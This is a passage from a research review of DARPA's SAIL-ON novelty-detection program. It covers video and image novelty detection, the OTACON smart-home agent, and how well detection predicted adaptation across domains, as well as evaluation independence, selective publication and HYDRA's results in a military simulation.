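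The researchers used two existing video networks, X3D and TimeSformer, to turn each clip into a list of features, meaning numbers that summarize what it shows. They left these networks unchanged after the first 409 activities. Only the final stage could learn, and they tried two kinds:

- A simple classifier called a clip unknown if even its most likely activity had a low probability.
- A clustering model grouped clips with similar features and could form new groups for unknown activities.

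When the clustering model received every label, it classified almost all clips as known. This gave it high accuracy in batches such as the sixth, where 97% of the test clips showed known activities.

Even with all the labels, the agents got worse at naming activities as the batches went on. The simple classifier did only slightly better with every label than with none. Prijatelj and colleagues concluded that the features did not suit the new activities. The final stage can learn from a label that a clip shows someone ironing hair, but the label cannot add a visual distinction that the network never learned to make.

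The agents were also bad at sorting unknown clips into separate activities. On a scale from 0 to 1, most scores were below 0.1, and none exceeded 0.4. The clustering model scored highest when it received no labels, and was the quickest to react to novelty. But the researchers suspected it simply called many clips unknown. Their measure of reaction time stops at the first novel clip the agent detects, so an agent that called every clip unknown would get a perfect score.

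The researchers separately tested nuisance novelties, which change how a video looks but not which activities it shows. For example, if someone knocks over a camera, the agent should still name the activities correctly when it sees them at an angle. The researchers applied six changes to familiar clips, including rotation, blur and inverted colors. Both networks lost accuracy, most of all with inverted colors and rotation, although blur hardly affected TimeSformer.

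*SMART-Vision* (2025), a survey of activity recognition, describes KOWL-718 as the largest and best-defined of the few open-world tests in the field. Researchers had not agreed on a common procedure or set of measures, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

### Missing familiar features

Image classifiers also depend on the features they learned in training. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposed that the leading methods for detecting new kinds of object mainly respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. DARPA funded the work, and the researchers ran the experiments themselves.

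An image classifier calculates how strongly each feature is present and gives each known class a score:

score for a class = sum over all features of (weight of the feature for that class × strength of the feature)

A common way to detect novelty is to report a new kind of object when the highest of these scores, known as the max logit, is low.

This invented network recognizes only cats and buses. Its cat score is fur plus whiskers, and its bus score is windows plus wheels. The network reports novelty if both scores are below 5.

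| Photo | Fur | Whiskers | Windows | Wheels | Highest score | Novelty reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | No |
| Guitar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Cat mostly hidden by a box | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Cat beside a guitar | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | No |
| Lynx | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | No |

The network reports the guitar without a feature for strings or a sound hole. It also reports the hidden cat, which is a false alarm. It misses the guitar beside the cat because the cat keeps the score high. In this network, another object can raise the feature values but never lower them, so no new object could bring the score below 8 while the cat is in full view.

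The same reasoning applies to new relations between familiar things. A cat driving a bus would produce high scores for both classes, so this detector would not flag it as novel.

### The evidence for the hypothesis

Other researchers had already found that images of new classes produce weaker features overall. In their own test, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the 10 classes in a standard image collection. On average, about 10 features exceeded a strength of 1 when the network processed an image from a known class, compared with about six for an image from a new class.

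That does not show whether the missing features belong to the object or the background. To find out, the researchers trained another network on eight classes, including birds, boats and dogs, and held out seven others, including cats and cars. They blurred the object in each familiar image and recorded which features weakened, since those features evidently responded to the object.

The researchers then measured the same features in 857 images of the held-out classes. Differences in the features that normally support a familiar class explained nearly all the variation in the novelty scores. The image with the strongest novelty signal scored 7.5 points below the average for familiar images, and these features accounted for 6.2 of those points. This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis because it links the detector's output to particular features.

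The researchers also tested three predictions:

- **The max logit should beat a method that measures distance from the known classes using all features.** It did on all five image sets. Its AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, compared with 0.45 to 0.63 for the distance method.
- **Hiding a familiar object should make it look new.** Blurring the familiar objects cut the AUC from 0.67 to 0.54.
- **Training on extra classes should improve detection.** Adding 80 classes to the original 10 raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the network ignored the extra classes when it calculated novelty.

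The second result is weaker support than it looks, because a detector that responded to new features might also report a blurred object as novel, since blur is itself unusual. The third result suggests a practical improvement, but images of new classes still activated fewer features after the extra training.

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that a detector would miss a new object beside a familiar one, but they did not test this. Their blurring experiment excluded photos with several objects. They suggested finding each object in the image and scoring it separately. This helps only if the program that finds objects can find unfamiliar ones, so they also proposed training detectors to look for any interesting content. The NovelCraft images from Polycraft pose a similar problem because the new object often occupies a small part of an otherwise ordinary scene.

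Later papers have built on the idea. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors also need to include novel features, because detectors limited to familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose new features the network does not capture. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases like the lynx, where a network confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one.

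Familiar features can also be missing because of a new species, poor light or an animal half hidden by grass. Each calls for a different response, but a low score doesn't distinguish between them. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, a thesis supervised by Dietterich, Tematelewo (2024) criticized vision systems for handling only one type of novelty. The thesis introduced a test with several types, based on wildlife photos from the Serengeti, and a system that identifies the type before choosing a response.

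### How OTACON monitors a smart home

Measuring how far an item lies from normal data works better when someone has chosen meaningful measurements in advance. Dietterich and Guyer give the example of irises, where one species stands out because its petals are short. Sensor readings in a home are closer to this case than the pixels of a photo are.

*Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* (Holder, Eaves and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent that works this way. The agent uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to identify what a resident is doing. Each time a reading changes, it chooses one of 11 activities, such as cooking, sleeping or taking medicine. Each instance covers one day and includes from a few hundred to more than 1,000 answers.

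The agent, OTACON, adds novelty handling to an ordinary classifier:

1. It learns a statistical model of the normal readings. The model groups measurements that vary together, and then groups similar records.
2. For each new record, it calculates the surprisal, −ln(probability). A record with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of 4.6, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9.
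3. It looks for a lasting shift in these values.
4. When a shift is likely enough, it reports novelty and estimates when the change began.
5. If accuracy has fallen, it retrains the classifier with records from after that point.

The developers found that training on novel records alone slowed recovery, so they kept some older records in the training data.

OTACON received correct labels only after reporting novelty, as in the program's image and video evaluations, but for half of its answers instead of 10%. The paper is inconsistent about what feedback the agent got before that. According to one passage, the environment gives the agent its accuracy so far after every answer, which would let it work out whether each answer was right, but according to another, this kind of feedback begins only after detection.

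### Results in the smart homes

The evaluators extended data from four real homes with synthetic readings. Each trial covered 200 days, and the novelty began at a random point between days 30 and 50. Each of the eight novelty types had 90 trials, 30 at each of three difficulty levels.

The baseline agent used the same kind of classifier but never retrained. A PTI of 0.5 means that the two agents were equally accurate.

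| Type | Change | CDT share | False alarms | Missed | Delay (days) | Initial PTI | Asymptotic PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Extra sensors start working | 17% | 0% | 83% | 103.0 | 0.505 | 0.506 |
| Agents | The resident's routine jumps ahead by one to 10 months | 94% | 3% | 2% | 13.5 | 0.512 | 0.543 |
| Actions | Another person's behavior replaces some or all of the resident's | 90% | 2% | 8% | 6.5 | 0.520 | 0.615 |
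| Relations | The sensors in one room stop working | 17% | 1% | 82% | 95.2 | 0.507 | 0.509 |
| Interactions | One to three visitors are in the home | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.576 | 0.608 |
| Environment | Cold makes motion sensors trigger at random | 57% | 11% | 32% | 36.5 | 0.499 | 0.540 |
| Goals | The resident pretends to leave home 6 to 18 times a day | 87% | 0% | 13% | 18.7 | 0.507 | 0.556 |
| Events | The day's activities speed up, by as much as 10 times | 22% | 0% | 78% | 48.2 | 0.511 | 0.517 |

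The rising PTI for the actions novelty is good evidence of adaptation. OTACON was about 1.1 times as accurate as the baseline agent at first and about 1.6 times as accurate by the end. A PTI only slightly above 0.5 is weaker evidence, because the developers had tuned OTACON's classifier further and OTACON was often more accurate than the baseline even before the novelty.

Object, relation and event novelties accounted for 219 of the 269 missed trials. For all three types, OTACON's accuracy over the first novel days was still slightly higher than the baseline agent's normal accuracy. The evaluators had expected the loss of a room's sensors to reduce performance immediately, but the classifier was resilient.

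The extra sensors could have made the classifier more accurate if it had learned to use them, but OTACON retrains only after its accuracy has fallen. The developers intended this rule to protect against nuisance novelties, but it also prevents OTACON from exploiting helpful ones.

OTACON detected visitors in less than a day on average and missed none, but its accuracy over the whole novel period was only 92% of the baseline agent's normal level. The classifier could not separate the resident's movements from the visitors'.

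When the novelty was a resident pretending to leave home, a harder version caused a larger initial drop in performance but a faster recovery. Holder, Eaves and colleagues thought the extra fake departures gave the classifier more examples to learn from.

### Comparisons with standard methods

The researchers also tested two standard detectors. One monitors the classifier's errors, and even after tuning it raised false alarms in at least 76% of trials for every novelty type. The other uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the distribution of each measurement has changed. The researchers set it to report novelty only when at least 60% of the measurements had changed.

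The second detector's false alarms seem to have depended mainly on the home:

| Home | Novelty types tested there | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Two homes with the same floor plan | Actions, interactions, environment | 9% to 14% |
| Third home | Objects, relations, goals, events | 63% to 78% |
| Fourth home | Agents | 88% |

False alarms occur before the novelty, so they reflect how much ordinary life in a home varies. The researchers used one setting for all the homes, and a separate setting for each might have narrowed OTACON's lead. On environment novelties, the second detector did better than OTACON, with a CDT share of 90% compared with OTACON's 57%, and slightly fewer false alarms.

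To see how much adaptation was possible, the researchers retrained a classifier after each day, giving it labels from the start of the trial. OTACON came close to this classifier's accuracy on most novelty types and exceeded it on action novelties, although OTACON had to detect the change before it received any labels.

### How independent the test was

Researchers at Washington State University, who also built the 3D CartPole and VizDoom tests, wrote the smart-home paper with two founders of Redpoll, a company that worked on OTACON. The evaluation counts as sealed because the developers did not learn what the novelties were until it was over. But the paper presents both the agent and the test, and the same authors tuned the rival detectors and interpreted the results.

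The developers had also prepared OTACON for new activities, but the evaluation included none. The evaluators had no real data on activities beyond the original 11, so every novelty changed how familiar activities appeared to the sensors.

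## Which novelties were missed, and why detection and adaptation came apart

Agents missed some novelties in every SAIL-ON domain with detection results, but many of those misses did little harm. In the sealed CartPole and smart-home tests, 395 of the 445 missed trials involved types of novelty that barely affected the agent's performance. Agents could also detect a novelty and still perform poorly. In Polycraft, the Tufts agent detected more than 90% of environment novelties but completed only about 40% of the games.

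### The domains side by side

The detection figures in this table are CDT shares. The tests measured different things, so some cells are empty.

| Domain and agent | Who chose the novelties | Detected most often | Detected least often | False alarms | Performance after the novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D CartPole, WOW agent (2022) | Evaluators (sealed) | Agents, actions: 100% | Interactions: 1% | 0% | Overall PTI of 0.47 to 0.56 |
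| VizDoom, baseline agent (2023) | Researchers running their own test | | | | Won 0% to 53% of games, down from 99% |
| Monopoly, ASU-Tufts agent (2021) | Evaluators (sealed) | Attributes: 75% to 90% | Representations: 32% to 52% | | Won 29% to 94% of games, compared with 77% without novelty |
| Monopoly, revised ASU-Tufts agent (2023) | Evaluators (sealed) | Actions, interactions: 100% | Relations: 80% to 100% | 0% | Won 74% to 99% of games |
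| Angry Birds, Datalab (2023) | ANU, which also ran the test | Objects: 65% | Relations: 27% | | Another agent, DQN Adapt, passed 44% of late levels after being told of the change |
| Polycraft, simplest Tufts agent (2024) | Evaluators (developers knew 216 of 288) | Relations, objects: 96% | Actions: 61% | 3% | Completed 64% of games |
| Smart home, OTACON (2025) | Evaluators (sealed) | Agents: 94% | Objects, relations: 17% | 3% | Asymptotic PTI of 0.51 to 0.62 |
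| Video, KOWL-718 agents (2022) | Researchers running their own test | | | | Got worse at naming activities from batch to batch |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because their baseline agents, opponents and trial lengths differ. Comparisons within a row are safer because they usually involve one agent and one procedure.

How easily a type of novelty is detected in one domain does little to predict how easily it is detected in another. Relation novelties were among the easiest for the Tufts agent to detect in Polycraft, but the CartPole agent detected only 3% of its relation novelties and OTACON 17%. The Polycraft planner immediately failed to find a plan when the traders moved to another room, whereas the smart home classifier did well enough after the sensors in one room stopped working. A change in CartPole's floor or friction may have had too small an effect to stand out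 from ordinary simulator errors.

### Why agents missed novelties

Some changes never reach the agent's sensors. Boult and colleagues imagine a second cart and pole that the CartPole agent cannot observe and that never affect the first. Lengthening the second pole would change the world without changing the agent's input. They call this an imperceptible novelty, and an agent could detect it only with a new sensor.

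Other changes are observable but make no difference to the task. In Angry Birds, HYDRA mistook a new orange bird for a familiar red one but could still play the level, and the points its shots earned gave little sign of the change.

An agent may also never take the action that would reveal the change, as with the Polycraft rival that traded only if the agent approached it. Goel and colleagues describe another version of this novelty, in which the rival always behaves like a trader. The actor model quickly detects that change and identifies the rival as acting like a trader. In the first version, the agent would have to explore more to find the hidden offer, because a better detector would not reveal it.

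Small changes can look like normal variation. HYDRA's Polycraft version compares the predicted number of objects with the observed number and ignores a difference of 2 or less. If a novelty left the agent with one plank fewer than predicted, HYDRA would treat the difference as noise. Mohan and colleagues set such thresholds by hand for each domain, after measuring how far off the predictions were in normal games.

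A lower threshold would catch smaller changes, but under SAIL-ON's rules even a few false alarms can spoil a trial. Goel and colleagues' agent, using the actor model, played three Polycraft trials that contained no novelty. It raised false alarms in only three of the 150 games, but they spoiled two of the three trials.

The last cause is that the agent cannot represent the change. The CartPole agent, which missed nearly all interaction novelties, had no way to represent coordination between the balls. Goel and colleagues treat an agent's representation as a hard limit on what it can capture. For example, their own agent cannot detect changes in the properties of properties or of relations, although they think their design could be extended to do so.

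More than one of these causes can apply to the same novelty. For example, the CartPole agent had no way to represent the balls' coordination, which also had little effect on balancing the pole.

### Whether missing a nuisance novelty is a failure

A nuisance novelty is roughly a real change that doesn't matter to the task. The same change can qualify under one of the two main published definitions but not the other.

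Goel and colleagues call a novelty a nuisance if, for every working plan that uses it, the agent already has one at least as short. Boult and colleagues compare two kinds of regret, meaning shortfall from the best possible action. Observation regret is calculated from what the agent could observe, and world regret from full knowledge of the world. They call a novelty a nuisance if the two differ significantly.

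The first change in the table is an invented example. The second adapts one from Boult and colleagues.

| Change | Comparing plans | Comparing regret |
|---|---|---|
| The Polycraft rival sells what the traders already sell, at the same price | Nuisance, because the new trade saves nothing | Not a nuisance, because neither kind of regret rises |
| An invisible pendulum sometimes knocks over the pole | Not a nuisance, if knowing about it would give the agent a working plan it otherwise lacks | Nuisance, if an agent that could see the pendulum would avoid it and one that couldn't would have no way to do better |

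A nuisance, as Boult and colleagues define it, can therefore do serious damage. The evaluators can also add a penalty for missed detection to world regret. That would make the rival's offer a nuisance too, because world regret would rise while observation regret stayed at zero.

Read literally, the formula in Goel and colleagues' definition counts a change that makes the task impossible as a nuisance, because no working plan uses the change. They rule this out in their explanation by adding that nuisances do not obstruct the task. The difference matters because an operator would want to know that the task had become impossible.

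SAIL-ON's CDT share counts every miss equally, whether the change was harmless or disastrous. Boult and colleagues recommended that evaluations avoid nuisance novelties or at least account for them in the scores. That is fair to an agent that only has to do the task, since missing a change that doesn't affect the task doesn't hurt its performance.

However, a change that is harmless now may matter later. Goel and colleagues describe a new character, the supplier, who trades a pogo stick for the usual ingredients. The trade doesn't help while the agent can craft the pogo stick itself. If crafting then fails, the supplier becomes the only way to get one, and an agent that has recorded the offer can switch to it immediately. Boult and colleagues similarly warned against deciding in advance what matters to a task.

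An agent that only has to win can ignore a nuisance novelty, so missing one counts as a failure only if the agent also has to keep its operator informed.

### Why good performance did not require detection

After the program ended, Holder and colleagues concluded that how well an agent reacts to novelty does not directly depend on detecting it accurately. They gave no figures for this, and one of them, Ted Senator, had managed the program. But the published results support their conclusion, since some agents performed well without detecting the novelty and others detected it but could not cope with it.

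An example from Goel and colleagues shows how an agent can cope with a novelty without detecting it. A self-driving car has to cross a river, but the bridge is closed and the car has no concept of a ferry. If a detour leads straight onto the ferry, the car can reach the other side without detecting anything new. But the car has to interpret the sign if a sign suggesting the ferry is all there is.

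Many Polycraft novelties were like the detour. The simplest Tufts agent correctly detected action novelties in only 61% of trials, but its usual plan still worked. Its NRP was 1.03, which means it scored slightly higher than the baseline agent had before the change.

All four versions of the Tufts agent detected environment novelties in 92% to 96% of trials, but none adapted well enough to complete more than 41% of the games.

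Holder and colleagues give a similar example from Go, where players have beaten strong programs with an unfamiliar strategy called a cyclic attack. A drop in performance helps reveal the attack, but the program has too little experience with it to counter it quickly.

Across the ten types of novelty in the Polycraft test, the correlation between the simplest agent's CDT share and its completion rate is about −0.5, though this is rough with so few types. The correlation is probably negative because a change that breaks the agent's plan is both easy to notice and hard to overcome, so it doesn't mean that detection hurt the agent.

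A better test is to improve detection and see whether performance improves. The actor model made the Tufts agent much better at detecting goal and action novelties, but completion rose only from 81% to 83% for goals and stayed at about 94% for actions. Completion was already high enough to leave little room for improvement.

Detection can also reduce task performance. The version with both the actor model and reinforcement learning detected 78% of action novelties, but its completion rate fell to 87%. Goel and colleagues thought false alarms could make an agent explore unnecessarily. Holder and colleagues likewise concluded that an agent has to divide its resources between looking for novelty and doing the task.

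The finding has limits, because some agents begin to adapt only after they detect a change. Coltrane won more Monopoly games with detection on than off, and HYDRA recovered from a heavier cart in CartPole only with its repairs. In both cases, an undetected change would have gone uncorrected. Averages over many novelties can hide this dependence on detection, because they include changes that needed no response and changes the agent had no response to.

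### The case for detection

An agent that handles a novelty by luck, without detecting it, cannot warn its operator. The simplest Tufts agent never reported that the rival in Polycraft had started collecting diamonds first, and it did fairly well only because its own planner happened to do the same. If the planner had put diamonds last, the rival could have left none, and the agent might have failed without detecting the cause.

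With the actor model, the agent detects that the rival is behaving unusually and records the unexpected action. At the start of the next game, it investigates by copying the rival, deliberately mining the diamonds early. The agent can also succeed without the actor model, but then it cannot report to an operator that the rival has changed.

This matters most when the next change is worse. The military test gave half credit for understanding just enough to call off the mission. If a jet survives because its usual course happens to avoid the longer-range missiles, its operator has no reason to change the next mission, which may take a different course.

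SAIL-ON measured false alarms before the novelty appeared, but its scores did not distinguish useful warnings from correct but unimportant ones. A warning is useful only if the operator can trust it, and an agent that reports every harmless change will waste the operator's time even if each report is correct.

Goel and colleagues saw a related problem in their own evaluation, where their agent missed some novelties because it prioritized making the pogo stick over finding them. They asked whether detection should be part of another task, as it was in SAIL-ON, or a separate goal with its own reward. A separate reward would let the agent decide how much performance to give up for a better chance of finding a change. They thought making detection the only task would quickly become impractical in a world with too many objects to investigate.

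### Whether characterizing a novelty helped

The program also expected characterization to help agents adapt, since an agent that knows what has changed should be able to choose a better response. But Holder and colleagues reported that the teams' ways of characterizing novelties had not significantly improved adaptation.

Four authors, including Bryan Loyall, reported that characterizing changes had not helped much. This is surprising because HYDRA and Coltrane adapt by revising their models to fit a change, which is a way of characterizing it. Loyall and colleagues also designed Coltrane to characterize changes quickly from limited observations.

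The two positions may be compatible, because "characterization" can mean different things. The program asked agents to describe each novelty using the novelty hierarchy. HYDRA could not determine from a description such as "relation novelty" which number to change. Its repair process identifies a number to change in order to improve the agent's predictions, whether or not the agent can name the official type.

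Agents can also adapt without understanding the change. When a collapsing platform in Angry Birds made HYDRA's usual shooting order fail, HYDRA moved the first pig to the end of its target list. Mohan and colleagues call this a blind strategy because it doesn't estimate which order would work best or identify why the old one failed. When birch trees in Polycraft had no rubber, the Tufts agent's reinforcement learner solved the problem by chopping them all down. OTACON retrained its classifier on recent data, which requires only an estimate of when the change began.

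Even an incorrect explanation can be good enough. In an invented example, a cart moves along a line and gets a push to the left or right with a force of 10 at every step. A steady wind then adds a force of 2 to the right.

| Agent's push | True force with wind | HYDRA's possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to the right | 12 to the right | Right pushes now have a force of 12 |
| 10 to the left | 8 to the left | Left pushes now have a force of 8 |

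HYDRA's list of adjustable values for CartPole does not include wind, but it has a separate value for the push in each direction. If HYDRA changed these to 12 and 8, it would predict the cart's movement perfectly and balance the pole as well as an agent that modeled the wind. Its predictions would fail only when the agent stopped pushing, because HYDRA would not predict that the cart would drift.

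The evidence for repair is also narrow. HYDRA's clearest success came from a test its own developers ran, and two changes accounted for most of Coltrane's extra wins in Monopoly. These tests show that an agent can benefit greatly from an accurate description of a novelty when its old behavior works badly and the description leads to a better plan. This is consistent with the finding that characterization made little difference overall, since the novelties in that comparison often lacked one of those conditions.

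A description of a novelty may be more useful to the operator than to the agent. Mohan and colleagues note that people can inspect HYDRA's repairs because each one changes a named part of the model. If the repair in the wind example changed the part that represents the motors, an engineer could check the motors. But Goel and colleagues warn that an agent may record a novelty in terms that don't match human concepts, especially if it learns with a neural network. A good score after a novelty doesn't show whether the agent understood the novelty as its designers would.

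### Acting to find out, or waiting for labels

Holder and colleagues also concluded that interactive and recognition tasks are fundamentally different. In an interactive task, an agent can investigate a suspected novelty and see the results immediately. For example, HYDRA shoots a bird at an unknown object in Angry Birds and picks up an unknown object in Polycraft. The Tufts agent talks to an unfamiliar character to find out what it offers.

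An image classifier cannot view an unfamiliar animal from another angle or observe it over time. It has to request a label to check its answer, and SAIL-ON's rules allowed such requests only after a report of novelty.

This rule makes detection more important in recognition tasks than in interactive ones. A Monopoly agent can adjust without reporting novelty because it still sees how much rent it pays and whether it wins. An image classifier gets no labels unless it reports novelty, and without them it can't learn what it is getting wrong. A recognition agent can still do well without labels if it is resilient, as OTACON was when a room's sensors stopped working. The finding that performance does not directly depend on detection therefore applies more readily to interactive tasks. In recognition tasks, the program's rules usually made reporting novelty the first step in adaptation.

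Interactive agents give up other things to get information. An agent that shoots a bird at an unknown object can't use that bird against a pig, and every command in Polycraft lowers the score. Exploration can also permanently damage the environment, whereas asking for a photo's label doesn't change what the photo shows.

Many interactive agents investigated little, although they were free to do so. The ASU-Tufts agent did not look for changes in Monopoly, and the Tufts agent in Polycraft kept its investigations short. When an action failed because an unknown precondition was not met, the Polycraft agent tried only holding a new object. Goel and colleagues acknowledged that such shortcuts saved time but left large blind spots. They suggested that future agents plan their own experiments instead of following fixed strategies.

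## How far the results can be checked and applied to other systems

SAIL-ON's evaluators hid the novelties so that developers could not prepare for them, but this also makes the results hard to check. A reviewer who doesn't know what an agent had to detect cannot judge how good its detection rate is. Holder and colleagues listed this problem among the program's lessons, but they still considered keeping evaluators and developers separate essential for building agents that can handle an open world.

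### What outsiders can check

Much of the test software is public, including sample novelties for VizDoom, a novelty generator for Monopoly and practice scenarios for Polycraft. The evaluators also revealed some of the hidden novelties as the program went on.

An outsider who has an agent's code can test it on public novelties to see whether it works as its developers describe. Reproducing its score on a sealed test would require the novelties used in that test, and neither ISI's private Monopoly generator nor the full set of 72 concealed Polycraft novelties appears to be public.

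Holder and colleagues do not give a full set of scores by team. They say many results came out separately, at a 2022 symposium and in the program's online code repository.

Publishing a novelty lets others check a result, but it also lets developers prepare for that novelty in the next test. Evaluators can partly avoid this by releasing each set of novelties after the evaluation that used it. The program ended in 2023, so keeping the remaining novelties secret protects the tests only if somebody plans to use them again.

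### Who published results

Ten teams built agents, but the 2025 journal issue that Holder and colleagues introduced has papers from only three of them. Most published scores come from the team that built the agent. A team with weak results has less reason to write a paper, and a team that writes one can choose which domain, version and measures to present, so the published scores are probably better than the program's average.

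The AIBIRDS novelty track shows how much selective publication can raise the average score, because the organizers published the scores of all six entrants. The average CDT share was 49%, and HYDRA had the highest, at 83%. If only the three best detectors had published, the published average would have been 73%.

Some conclusions hold despite this bias. A single sealed result is enough to show that an agent could detect a certain kind of change. Weak results that developers report for their own agent are also credible, as with the CartPole agent that missed nearly all relation and interaction novelties. Comparisons of one agent with and without its novelty handling are more informative than raw scores, although developers can also choose which comparisons to publish. But the papers do not show how well a typical SAIL-ON agent performed or which team's approach was best.

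### Why nobody could measure difficulty in advance

A score is easier to interpret if the reader knows how difficult the test was. Doctor and colleagues distinguished the complexity of a domain, which describes its space of possibilities, from difficulty, which is the challenge that a specific novelty poses within that space. They hoped measuring complexity would help predict difficulty.

A domain can become more complex while its tasks become less difficult. In one of their examples, adding a boulder to a maze makes the maze more complex because it now contains another kind of object, but the boulder may block a wrong path and make the exit easier to find. They left open whether tasks in a more complex domain must be more difficult or are only more difficult on average.

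Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues tested several measures of domain complexity in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023). In 2D CartPole, they raised gravity from 9.8 to 250 meters per second squared, which cut a DQN agent's average performance by about half. The table compares the normal game with the high-gravity version and with 3D CartPole.

| Measure | Flat CartPole | Flat, high gravity | 3D CartPole |
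|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of action sequences that keep the pole up | 11.7% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Inequality among the scores of about 1,400 trained agents (Gini index) | 0.092 | 0.097 | 0.026 |
| Variety of the agent's observations (entropy) | 20.6 | 17.6 | 100.0 |

The measures clearly distinguish the flat game from the 3D one, but they barely reflect the change in gravity. The first two change by about 5%, and the variety of observations falls, even though the task becomes much harder for the agent. The measures therefore describe differences between domains better than the effect of a novelty within one.

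Comparing domain sizes doesn't help much either. The same researchers estimate that 3D CartPole with one ball has about 10²⁴ possible states, the Polycraft task about 10⁶⁰, and Monopoly up to about 10⁸⁰. Yet agents detected relation novelties far more often in Polycraft than in CartPole.

Difficulty also depends on what the agent can do. For example, a Polycraft agent might have to walk 12 steps to a tree, seven straight and five diagonal, and then chop it. It can take the steps in any order, which gives 792 successful sequences. With 43 possible actions at each of 13 steps, there are about 1.7 × 10²¹ sequences, so an agent acting at random would almost never get the wood. An agent that can plan a route could do this easily, and one that can teleport needs only two commands.

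In *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, Pereyda and Holder (2020) proposed measuring a domain's complexity by finding the simplest agent that reaches each level of performance and adding up the complexity of these agents. Doctor and colleagues illustrated this with DQN agents that trained at one gravity and were tested at another. When gravity rose, the agents needed more layers to perform equally well.

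Evaluators can grade a novelty by how much it hurts an agent's performance only after someone has trained and tested the agent, and the grade applies to that kind of agent. HYDRA, which plans with a physics model, lost little performance when gravity in 3D CartPole roughly doubled. An evaluator who graded that novelty by how much it hurt a DQN agent could have misjudged its difficulty for HYDRA.

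The labels "easy", "medium" and "hard" were the evaluators' predictions. Doctor and colleagues tied them to both detection and adaptation in 2022, but only to adaptation in 2023. The 2023 description fits the sealed CartPole test better, because the hard action novelties disrupted balancing the most but took the least time to detect.

Difficulty grades can also overlap. In the random missile ranges that Chadwick and colleagues proposed, the averages for easy and medium novelties are 5 km apart, with standard deviations of 2 km and 2.5 km. An easy novelty would have a longer range than a medium one about 6% of the time. They noted that many teams avoided this by using ranges with fixed limits.

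### From games to a military simulation

Moving an agent from a simple simulator to a more realistic setting can cause false alarms. Doctor and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose developers built its planning system in a simulator, where every change in a sensor reading meant a real change in the situation. At sea, noise constantly changes the readings. A system that treats every change as real keeps finding discrepancies and replanning, so the vehicle can freeze or drift off course. The developers solved this by grouping the readings into broader ranges before they reached the planner.

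SAIL-ON's military test was a step toward such conditions, although it was still a simulation. The table compares Chadwick and colleagues' examples of each type of novelty with the changes that *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) describes for its tests of HYDRA.

| Type | Example from Chadwick and colleagues | Change described by Chao and colleagues |
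|---|---|---|
| Objects | There is a civilian town or embassy nearby | Something the aircraft must not hit is near the target |
| Agents | There are more missile launchers | Enemy missiles have a longer range |
| Actions | A launcher is a decoy | Not tested |
| Relations | A launcher is closer to a civilian town | The target is harder to destroy |
| Interactions | A launcher or the target is harder to destroy | Not tested |
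| Environment (or rules) | Everyone's weapons fire after a delay | Severe weather affects part of the route |
| Goals | A launcher hunts the jet instead of guarding the target | Enemy aircraft patrol a different area |
| Events | An enemy fighter appears during the mission | A new, advanced enemy aircraft appears |

A target that is harder to destroy counts as an interaction novelty in one paper and a relation novelty in the other. In slides for an earlier talk, Chadwick and colleagues also listed the enemy fighter as an environment novelty instead of an event novelty. So results by novelty type are no easier to compare here than in the games.

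In the test, aircraft had to destroy a radar station without being shot down by a missile launcher. Each campaign had 20 battles, and the researchers introduced a novelty at a random point. HYDRA checked its predictions and repaired its model only between battles.

Chao and colleagues used two simulators. The more realistic one adds noise, hidden information and chance events that build on one another. It produced the first five columns of figures, and the simpler one produced the last.

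| Novelty | Detected | False alarms | Target destroyed before | Target destroyed after | Aircraft survived after | Target destroyed after, simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100% | 0% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Agents | 100% | 22% | 78% | 9% | 64% | 100% |
| Relations | 100% | 17% | 83% | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| Environment | 94% | 0% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 85% |

The developers had decided that HYDRA should call off the mission when an attack would also hit something off limits. HYDRA hit the forbidden object in 5% of the novel battles, a good result compared with 100% for the baseline agent. The 100% detection rate means little, however, because the agent learned what it had hit from a news report after the battle.

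A simulator's realism can greatly affect the results. When the missile range was increased, HYDRA detected the change in both simulators, but its success rate afterward was 100% in the simpler one and 9% in the realistic one. In the realistic simulator, HYDRA still kept 64% of its aircraft, while the baseline agent lost all of its aircraft and never destroyed the target.

The samples seem to have been very small. In the realistic simulator, the percentages for each type fit a single campaign of 20 battles. For the missile range, nine normal battles and 11 novel ones would give exactly the published figures, so the 9% would mean one success in 11 battles.

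The detection and false-alarm figures also appear to be per battle instead of per trial. Under SAIL-ON's usual rule, false alarms would have spoiled two of these four campaigns. In both, the false-alarm rate matches the share of normal battles in which HYDRA failed to destroy the target, so it may have flagged chance failures as novelty.

HYDRA also succeeded with wrong explanations. In the simpler simulator, it responded to the changed patrols and the new enemy aircraft by increasing the missile range in its model. The longer range made it steer around the area, which kept it away from the enemy aircraft. It destroyed the target in every battle after these changes, but only 50% of its aircraft survived.

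For severe weather, HYDRA had to work out where on the route the storm was. A storm anywhere on the route could explain one failed flight, so HYDRA's first explanation was often wrong. After the developers added a memory of the places HYDRA had already tried, it found a storm three map squares from the start in three repairs.

These tests are weak evidence that HYDRA could handle military changes its developers had not foreseen. The developers chose by hand what HYDRA could repair: weather zones, no-fly zones, forbidden objects near a target, missile ranges, and how much damage an enemy could take. Four of the six tested changes correspond directly to items on that list. HYDRA's developers also wrote the paper with researchers from the Navy center that had helped design the military domain, so the paper is not an independent check.

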